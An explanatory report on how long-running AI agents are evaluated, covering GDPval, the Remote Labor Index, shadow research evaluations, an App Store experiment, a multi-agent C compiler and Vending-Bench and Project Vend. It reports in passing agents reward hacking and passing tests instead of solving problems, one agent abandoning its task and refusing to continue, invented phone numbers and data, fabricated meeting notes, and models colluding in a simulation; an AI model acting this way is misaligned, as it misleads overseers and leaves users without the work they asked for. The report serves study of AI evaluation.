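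Stricter judging can shorten a time horizon considerably. The agent in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. If reviewers rejected a quarter of its passing work at every task length, its 50% horizon would fall to 54 minutes. If they rejected half, it would have no 50% horizon, because its success rate would stay below 50% even on the shortest tasks. In practice, reviewers may reject less of the work on short tasks, where there is less to get wrong.

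The evidence that stricter judging also slows the trend is weaker. The models' test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than their acceptance rates. But when METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check the particular change they accompany, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the maintainers found valid work on only one. In this sample, the tests erred mostly by accepting changes they should have rejected.

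### Comparing products with an expert's

When evaluators can't say in advance what a good product looks like, they can ask whether it is as good as a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for a wide range of office work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. These had the highest total wages among the mostly digital occupations in those sectors.

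They then recruited people from these occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn work they had done into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and the longest take several weeks. There are 1,320 tasks, and the main results cover 220 of them, five from each occupation.

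The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled products, and rank the products. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 study. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. This is close to parity but still below it. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score 55% if graders called a tenth of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly.

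A comparison doesn't show whether either product is good enough to use. Two plans for a second kiosk might both be sound or both lose money, and a shopkeeper could still say which was better. The model's score therefore doesn't measure the share of tasks an employer could hand over to it.

Graders also respond to presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that told it to check its work more rigorously, including how the files looked. Many employers would care about layout too, so the graders' preference for it isn't simply a bias. But the graders may also have recognised some of the models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

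GDPval is less open-ended than the length of its tasks suggests. Each request gives the full context, and the model has one attempt with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that working out what to do often takes effort in real jobs, and the models they tested did worse when the request included less context. The equivalent for the kiosk would be to tell the system which customers the second shop should serve, how much it may cost and what the plan must cover, and then judge how well it wrote the plan.

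Expert graders are slow and expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the comparisons. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The five-point difference may matter more than it seems to.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently. Two people who are each right 82.4% of the time will agree 71% of the time, since 0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71. A model that agrees with each of them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time. The difference between people and the model is larger when several graders vote. The majority of three people would be right about 92% of the time, because two of them are unlikely to make the same mistake. Asking the same model three times might help very little, since it may make the same mistake each time.

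A model grader could, for example, consistently rate longer documents higher, and more comparisons would not remove this error. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts as graders, and they don't provide automated results for all 220 tasks.

### Work that a client would accept

The idea of judging machines by whether people would employ them is older than language models. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an employment test. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

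Employers already have to decide what counts as acceptable work, so an evaluator using Nilsson's test doesn't need to invent a pass mark. But much of a job is work that nobody assigns. For example, a shopkeeper might notice that the café next door has closed and start selling coffee. An evaluator who tests only assigned tasks doesn't measure this initiative.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the idea to 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer received and the finished work. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

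An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Reviewers compare their work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

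The best models scored 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index within about a month of each other. Different standards may explain part of the gap. On GDPval, a model can tie with an expert on one task and lose badly on another, while a client on the Remote Labor Index accepts or rejects a whole project. But the Remote Labor Index projects were also about four times as long on average, and many required visual design or 3D modeling. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same graders apply both standards to the same work.

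A client's standard also depends on the price. The kiosk's owner might accept a mediocre plan for five dollars and reject the same plan for five hundred. She might accept a weak plan because she needs one tomorrow or doesn't know enough about retail to spot its faults.

In both the Remote Labor Index and METR's study of maintainers, the decisions were hypothetical, because nobody had to pay for the work or maintain the code afterwards. Real acceptance is better evidence that someone wants the result, but the standard can be low. Apple's reviewers can approve an app that nobody wants, and a shop can make a profit by luck.

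### Judgement by people who have done the same work

A client may be unable to tell good research from research that merely looks plausible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore chose judges who had spent months on the same questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers review what the agents produced. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their results.

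Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other is about detecting when the data a model receives, here tables of figures, has shifted from the kind it received before. Neither paper was public, so an agent couldn't have memorised the answers in training or found them online.

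Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had $3,000 to run the model, further credits for experiments on specialised chips, a computer and internet access. Each could also delegate work to copies of itself and get reviews of its drafts from AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked the agents to make their papers more readable, but gave no hints about how to answer the questions.

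The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, they gave the paper on personas a 2 (reject) and the paper on shifting data a 1 (strong reject). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

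Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs, including poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents also dropped promising ideas after testing them on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. When AI reviewers found fundamental flaws, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

They were also bad at backtracking. The agent working on shifting data rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours, then didn't change direction again in the remaining days. Both agents managed their resources poorly and left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Finally, they drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

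These failures affect what the criterion can show about goals. An agent that stops early with money left, while its own reviewers are still rejecting the paper, isn't making full use of its abilities, which Everitt and colleagues would count as weaker goal-directedness. But Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents underestimated how much they could do in a few hours because they learned from people, who work much more slowly. If so, their apparent lack of persistence is partly a misjudgement of time.

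The task may also have encouraged bad papers. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer. An agent whose ideas had all failed therefore had a reason to present the failures as a finding. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

To check whether the OpenClaw scaffold had caused the failures, they repeated the task on shifting data with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its money differently but no better, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Its one improvement on the first agent was finding a dataset in which the shift had happened in the real world. The repeat makes the scaffold a less likely cause, but it covers only one question.

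The reviewers' expertise makes their criticisms more credible, but it also gives them a reason to prefer the approach they took themselves. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who both belong to the core team behind the evaluations, add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they hold a well-known position in the debate about whether AI will soon automate AI research, and that this could affect how they run such studies. They recruited collaborators with other views and would like to include committed opponents in future teams.

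Before the runs, twelve of the collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve, and this didn't happen.

In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers, who design evaluations professionally, scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, though press accounts differ on how useful they were. Automatic tests would be a poor substitute for METR's staff because an evaluation can run without errors and produce precise scores without measuring anything useful.

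In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If models are worse judges of arguments, replacing human graders with them will be riskiest on the most open-ended work. The philosophy result also depends on whose scores count as correct.

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations did somewhat better. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of the agents' own reviews. But most of those reviews gave a weak reject to papers that the experts rejected outright, and they listed the worst faults alongside many minor ones. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both final papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stricter AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

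### How far graders agree

Expert judgement is subjective, and graders often disagree. Graders on GDPval agreed 71% of the time, and maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their projects had already merged. Academic reviewers disagree too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

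These two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 24 out of 100 papers, and both accept 12 of the same papers. The committees then disagree on 24 papers, roughly a quarter of the total, and each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. Most of the papers they agree on are ones both reject.

One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of an AI agent's ability, particularly if its developer submitted many papers and reported only the successes. Clear rejections are more informative. The two shadow evaluations ended in scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, well below the acceptance threshold, and the reviewers rated their own confidence at 5 and 4 out of 5. Another reviewer might have given a 3, but would have had to disagree strongly with these reviewers to accept either paper. Still, each paper had only one such verdict, and a confident reviewer can be biased.

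When scores are averaged over many comparisons, graders' random mistakes pull them towards 50%. If GDPval's graders choose the worse product 17.6% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a model whose work is really better in 30% of comparisons will appear to win 37% of them. This makes weak models look closer to experts than they are. It hardly changes scores that are already near 50%, such as Claude Opus 4.1's.

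High agreement between graders can also be misleading when nearly all the work fails. If two graders each accepted 2.5% of the freelance projects at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject almost all of them. An evaluator has to include some acceptable work to show that graders can recognise it. METR included the human-written changes for this reason, and they also showed how often its maintainers rejected work that was good enough.

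An automatic test usually gives the same result every time, which avoids disagreement between graders. But if it accepts code without checking the documentation, running it again won't reveal the problem. Human graders are less consistent, but their disagreements at least show that a verdict is uncertain.

Researchers could improve shadow evaluations by adding a human comparison like METR's. They could give a researcher who is new to the question the same six days and budget as the agent, then have the original authors grade both papers without knowing who wrote which. If the newcomer's paper also scored 2 out of 6, six days might be too short, or the authors might be too attached to their own approach. A score of 5 would make both explanations for the agent's low score much less likely.

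## Evaluations built on one long project

Testing how an AI system runs a real kiosk for a month takes a month, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions. For tasks like this, researchers often use open-world evaluations, in which a system attempts a single hard project once, or at most a few times. They base most of their conclusions on the system's logs.

Evaluations built on one long project test what a system can do at best. Benchmarks need many tasks because they estimate an average, and a low average can hide rare but important successes. If an agent published a phone app in one of twenty attempts, it would score 5%, yet a spammer willing to pay for twenty attempts could already use it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that abilities that now require a large budget and favourable conditions may soon be widespread, so one success can give companies and governments time to prepare.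 For the same reason, they let people solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, since a run that ended there would not show whether the agent could do the rest of the project.

### Publishing an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, to run such evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Other researchers had already tested coding extensively, so CRUX was more interested in the paperwork. To publish an app, a developer has to obtain digital certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms and satisfy Apple's reviewers.

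The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the scaffold that the shadow evaluations later used. It had a virtual Mac with wide permissions and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-sharing site GitHub. Setup took the researchers about eight hours and $50 in model fees. They also did two dry runs, stopping both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the main run, they checked on the agent once a day. The agent succeeded if the app was published. The researchers also counted interventions and separated the unavoidable ones from those that reflected the agent's limits.

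The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple then took ten days to approve the app. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 was spent on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on waking the agent every five minutes, which the scaffold did so that it could check whether Apple had replied.

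The agent spent about 0.3% of the ten days building and submitting the app. If an experienced developer needed eight hours for the same app and forms, the whole task would take little more than eight hours of human work, because a person can glance at a status page once a day. A thirty-day review would have tripled the run time without making the task much more demanding.

The wait did test the agent's memory, however. While monitoring the review, the agent couldn't find the Apple account login that the researchers had given it earlier, so it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing that login. The agent searched its memory, then found an access key on the computer that let it check the app's status without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a failure of memory management rather than a lack of capability, since the agent recovered once someone prompted it. But finishing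 a long task includes keeping track of such details for days, which Bent calls temporal coherence.

That was the only one of the five interventions Kapoor and colleagues counted against the agent. They explain the other four in their essay on the experiment. Apple prevents software from clicking on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so people had to handle these and log in to the developer account. People also restarted OpenClaw after it crashed, and they approved the final release, as Apple's policies require.

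A human contractor would also need the account's owner to confirm a login or approve a release. The crash is harder to excuse. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as an infrastructure failure and acknowledge that this was a judgement call. If the system under test includes both the model and the scaffold, the crash is the system's own failure, and the number of avoidable interventions rises from one to two.

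The count also leaves out the phone number that the agent invented for Apple's review form, which was one reserved for fiction. If the agent had asked the researchers for a real number, they might have recorded another avoidable intervention. An evaluator should therefore also list the errors that nobody corrected, which in this case meant reading the logs afterward.

More encouragingly, the logs also showed that partway through the review the agent began, unprompted, to delegate the checks to subagents (further instances of the model that handle part of the work) and to keep shorter daily notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3, or from $8,400 to $720 over ten full days. The researchers had partly created the expense by waking the agent every five minutes, when OpenClaw's normal interval is 30. Even so, the agent improved its way of working without instructions, which could not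 have been learned from Apple's approval of the app.

The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot on its App Store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved it without substantive objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could understand a rejection, fix the app and resubmit it.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it because they feared that agents could flood the store with spam. A spammer would need to do the eight hours of setup only once, so with a thousand apps, each would take less than 30 seconds of setup and cost $25 to build and submit.

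### Other long projects

The table compares five other projects from the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, which covers February 2025 to March 2026. The models are now several generations old, so their failures are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

| Project | Length | People's role | Cost | Result | Main dispute or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | Two weeks | One researcher built and improved the tests and scaffold | About $20,000 | Compiles Linux and other large programs | How well it works beyond its tests |
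| Web browser (Cursor) | One week | Setup | Estimates conflict | Displays simple websites | How much of it the agents wrote, and whether it worked |
| Claude Plays Pokémon (Anthropic) | Weeks | Setup | Not disclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Spent about 80 hours stuck in one place |
| AI Village (AI Digest) | Since April 2025 | Setup | About $50,000 a year | Made word games and launched a newsletter | False claims and unproductive loops |
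| Office tasks (Epoch AI) | Hours | Setup | Subscriptions of $20–200 a month | Partly completed two of three tasks | Invented data and trouble with on-screen controls |

The compiler is the best documented of these. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write it in the programming language Rust, without internet access. A loop in the scaffold started a new session whenever one ended. There were nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours if all 16 agents ran throughout the two weeks. In each new session, the agent had to work out where the project stood from the code and notes that earlier sessions had left.

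Carlini told the agents to keep going until the compiler was perfect, but he notes that they had no choice, because the loop never ended. Much of their persistence therefore came from the scaffold, as in Greenblatt's comparison with a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps assigning the next task. Unlike that employee, the agents chose their own tasks, usually the next most obvious problem. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file that the others could see, so that they wouldn't duplicate its work.

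Kapoor and colleagues list Carlini's role as monitoring, which understates it. He never had to tell an agent how to fix a bug, but he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that showed the agents whether they were making progress. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks. Later, all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while trying to compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a few files with the new one. This got the project moving again by letting the agents work on different bugs.

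The result was a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Its output for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, nearly twice the limit, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Carlini also reports that the programs the new compiler produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.

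Outsiders found more faults in the compiler. In *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a tester found that the compiler's optimisation settings had no effect on its output. "Hello World", the program that beginners write first, initially failed to compile because the compiler couldn't find some standard files. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, compares Claude's compiler to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. Lattner thinks some of its design choices were aimed at passing tests instead of solving the general problem.

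These criticisms don't contradict Carlini, who said the compiler couldn't yet replace a real one. Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to uncertainty about what the project measured. The project gives strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people can depend on.

The claims about Cursor's browser are harder to assess. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported the claim that they ran for a week without human intervention. According to Kapoor and colleagues, though, only two or three agents were working effectively until they were reorganised into a hierarchy. Some agents then planned, others carried out the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project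 was complete. If Cursor's engineers designed this hierarchy after watching the first arrangement fail, the week without intervention depended on their earlier help.

Even the browser's cost is unclear. Kapoor and colleagues give about three billion tokens (pieces of text, about three-quarters of a word each) and $10,000 to $50,000. But Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes Cursor as saying the agents wrote "trillions of tokens". At the same price per token, two trillion tokens would cost about $7 million to $33 million. The two token counts may refer to different amounts of work.

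Critics also questioned whether the agents had built the browser from scratch. On the forum Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that it used existing components for reading web pages and running scripts, some of them from Servo, a human-written browser engine. One user who tried to build the program reported 32 errors. In *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* (2026), Willison describes another critic who directed a single agent for three days and got a working page renderer in 20,000 lines, with no outside Rust components. The critic steered that agent, so it isn't a fair comparison of independence, but it does show that the number of agents and the amount of code aren't good measures of a project's difficulty.

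Claude Plays Pokémon shows that a model can work for a long time and make little progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played *Pokémon Red* on a public livestream and spent about 80 hours stuck in a cave. Most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours, according to Kapoor and colleagues. The model kept playing, but persisting is different from steering past obstacles, which is what Soares describes. Kapoor and colleagues are inconsistent about how much help the model had. They give human intervention as one reason for calling the project an open-world evaluation, but their table lists setup as people's only role.

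In the AI Village, several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. The project has run for many months, but the goals change, so no single task has lasted that long. Models from late 2025 made fewer of the mistakes common in earlier ones and could sustain work for several weeks. Since no one can say in advance exactly what a successful fundraiser should achieve, the Village is more useful for discovering how agents fail than for measuring how long a task they can finish.

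Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave agents three tasks from his own job. They had to recreate an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 parameters, write an article about AI progress, and move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Moving an article is easy for an office worker, but they struggled with basic operations on the screen. The agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for work with text. Applying that ratio to METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes for visual work. The CRUX agent avoided much of this difficulty by using typed commands where it could, though in the dry runs it also took screenshots and clicked on permission requests.

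Epoch's MirrorCode asks agents to reimplement large existing programs. Tom Adamczewski and colleagues titled their preliminary results "Evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks", where "weeks-long" presumably refers to how long the tasks would take a human. Success is clearly defined, because the new program should behave like the old one. MirrorCode can therefore show that an agent can do a lot of engineering, but it doesn't test whether the agent can decide what is worth building.

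### How much one success proves

An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time may still succeed on its first attempt, so a single success shows only that success is possible. The problem is worse when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. If ten teams each try a project with a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a best-case result is weak evidence of reliability, and they recommend also reporting an agent's success rate for a given budget when researchers can afford to measure it.

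A single failure is even less informative about the best a system can do, since an agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing its first attempt. Logs help because one long run can contain many similar situations. If the kiosk system forgets its promises to six of eight customers during one month-long run, that suggests a weakness in its memory. But the six failures may share one cause, such as a damaged notes file, so they are weaker evidence than failures in six separate months.

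Evaluators can repeat shorter projects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models three times on each of 36 AI research tasks, for 756 runs in total. It distinguishes a model's average result from its best of three. The difference can be large, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. To make this many runs feasible, the study used tasks that had time limits of 2 to 12 hours and could be scored automatically. Running the compiler project three times with each of seven models would cost about $420,000, and someone would have to judge 21 compilers.

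For the same reason, one-off projects are a poor way to rank models. Two runs of the same model may differ more than single runs of two different models, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim otherwise. One-off projects can still reveal large improvements. Carlini has tried the compiler project on successive Claude models. Early versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler, Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real-world projects, and Opus 4.6 could produce one that compiled Linux. This is convincing evidence of progress if the tests and scaffold stayed the same, but if Carlini improved them between models, those changes would account for part of the gain.

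Many of these reports come from people with an interest in the result. Anthropic and Cursor sell the kinds of tool they tested. In another project from the survey, an OpenAI employee reported that a model had worked for 25 hours and written 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but no one independent has evaluated it. Kapoor and colleagues aren't entirely independent either, since they include a member of AI Digest, which runs the AI Village, and Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who ran another of the ten projects. Publishing the material reduces this problem. Anthropic released the compiler's source code and full history, which let outsiders find faults that Carlini hadn't mentioned.

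However, reading the logs takes a long time. *Transect* (2026) reexamined the log of one of the shadow evaluations, in which the agent and its subagents had generated 13 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all. Reading only the main agent's part would leave out the 89% that the subagents generated. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of both agents. Researchers therefore rely partly on software to find interesting passages, but both they and the software may miss something important.

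An agent with internet access may also find the answer instead of working it out. This is legitimate in a real errand, since a person would search the web too, but success then doesn't show that the agent could handle a problem nobody has solved. Cutting off the internet doesn't fully solve this. The compiler agents had no internet access, but Lattner says the code of existing compilers was clearly in Claude's training data, and that Claude had effectively translated large parts of it into Rust. He doesn't regard this as cheating, because he learned from GCC when he built Clang. Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem in their shadow evaluations by using unpublished research questions.

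### Six recommendations

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published project lacked at least one important safeguard, such as a clear statement of what it measured or a record of human help. They recommend that evaluators say exactly which ability they are testing and what a success would imply, and record when, why and how people stepped in. They also recommend doing dry runs first, monitoring the agent automatically while it works, analysing and publishing the logs, and reporting the cost.

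Recording how much humans helped can change an evaluation's conclusion. In Papailiopoulos's project, agents tried to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to work as a general-purpose computer. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both resorted to reward hacking when they worked alone, but Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. A report that mentioned only the successful run would credit Claude Code with finding an approach that may have depended on that guidance.

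Monitoring and dry runs make an evaluation safer and more informative, but they can also make a system look more independent than it is. A monitor might have caught the invented phone number before Apple received it, but if a person had then supplied the right number, that would have been another intervention. Dry runs let engineers fix faults in the scaffold before the official count begins. A developer who needed twenty dry runs to get one flawless performance would have shown much less than one who needed two, so the report should include the number of dry runs and what changed after each.

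None of the six requires repeated runs, but reporting the cost of each stage shows which stages could affordably be repeated. The CRUX experiment cost roughly $1,000. For the same amount, the researchers could have had the agent build the app and prepare its paperwork 40 times. Experienced developers could have judged the results without burdening Apple's reviewers. That would have given a rough success rate for most of the work, and only the ten-day review would have depended on a single attempt.

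## Agents that run a business with real money

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test that needs no graders. An AI system gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. As Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes it, the system would have to think of an original product, write a plan for selling it online, find manufacturers and list it for sale. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*, Suleyman wanted to measure what a machine can do as well as what it can say, which he calls "artificial capable intelligence". He expected a system to pass within two years.

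Evaluators like profit as a measure because it gives an open-ended task a numerical result. They don't have to specify the steps in advance or ask experts which of two business plans they prefer. Profit is also hard to fake, since someone outside the test has to choose to pay. A system can rarely earn much with one clever answer, because it has to find suppliers, keep stock and deal with customers for weeks.

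Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, while a simple script that picked mutual funds might pass it given enough time. At a 7% annual return, $100,000 grows to $1 million in 34 years. The test therefore needs a deadline, and the money has to come from selling something.

### A vending machine in software

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a much smaller business, a single simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses. They made each part of the job easy so that the difficulty would be in doing it consistently over a long time.

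The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the vending machine. It can search the web, email wholesalers, check its storeroom and balance, and keep notes. A second agent stands in for a human helper who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets prices when told to. When the agent emails a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply, using facts about that company from the web. A formula determines how much customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, the usual sales, and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some randomness.

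Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus its unsold stock, valued at purchase price.

One person who had never seen the task played for five hours, completed 67 simulated days and finished with $844. At that pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models, averaging $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. The totals are only roughly comparable because the limit is on messages, not days, and some runs covered far more trading than the human's did.

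Most breakdowns began when the agent told its helper to fill the machine before the goods had arrived. The wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and the agent gave the instruction that morning, but the goods came later in the day. The helper reported an error, which the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that a $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

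Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because they ran out of memory. An agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after it reached that limit. Across the models, the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped were barely correlated (0.17). A false belief about the stock did more damage than a full memory, which fits the earlier point that one wrong fact can cause many errors.

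The second version is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year, during which some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules, reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the starting balance and daily fee are unchanged. An agent that did nothing would therefore run out of money after 250 days, so an agent must make sales to stay solvent all year.

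In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, the highest in Andon Labs' latest simulated test. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, nearly six times as much, though no one has achieved that score. Competition among the models may have lowered their earnings. Newer models have come out since, so the record may now be higher.

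### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same job with a real fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold to Anthropic's staff, who could write to it on Slack and paid real money. But Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. Andon Labs' employees also restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

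Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and refused to sell dangerous items. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where staff could get it for free. Its largest loss came from a craze for tungsten cubes, which it bought in bulk and sold below cost.

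Customers could also talk Claudius into almost any discount. When an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for staff made little sense if 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model gave in so easily because it was trained as a helpful assistant.

On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff questioned this, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to normal only after it wrote itself a note that described a meeting that never happened and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

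A second report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months that followed. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to offices in New York and London. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures account for the pay of the people who stocked the shelves or the cost of running the models.

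Besides running on newer models, Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep records on its customers and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and counts this instruction among the most effective changes. The shop's better decisions therefore came partly from the tools and instructions. Because these changed over the same months as the model, the improved results don't show how much better the newer models were at running a shop. The customers also changed, as many had grown tired of haggling.

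Adding a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, helped less. Cash set sales targets, and the shopkeeper needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same model, so the manager had much the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper.

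### How much people did

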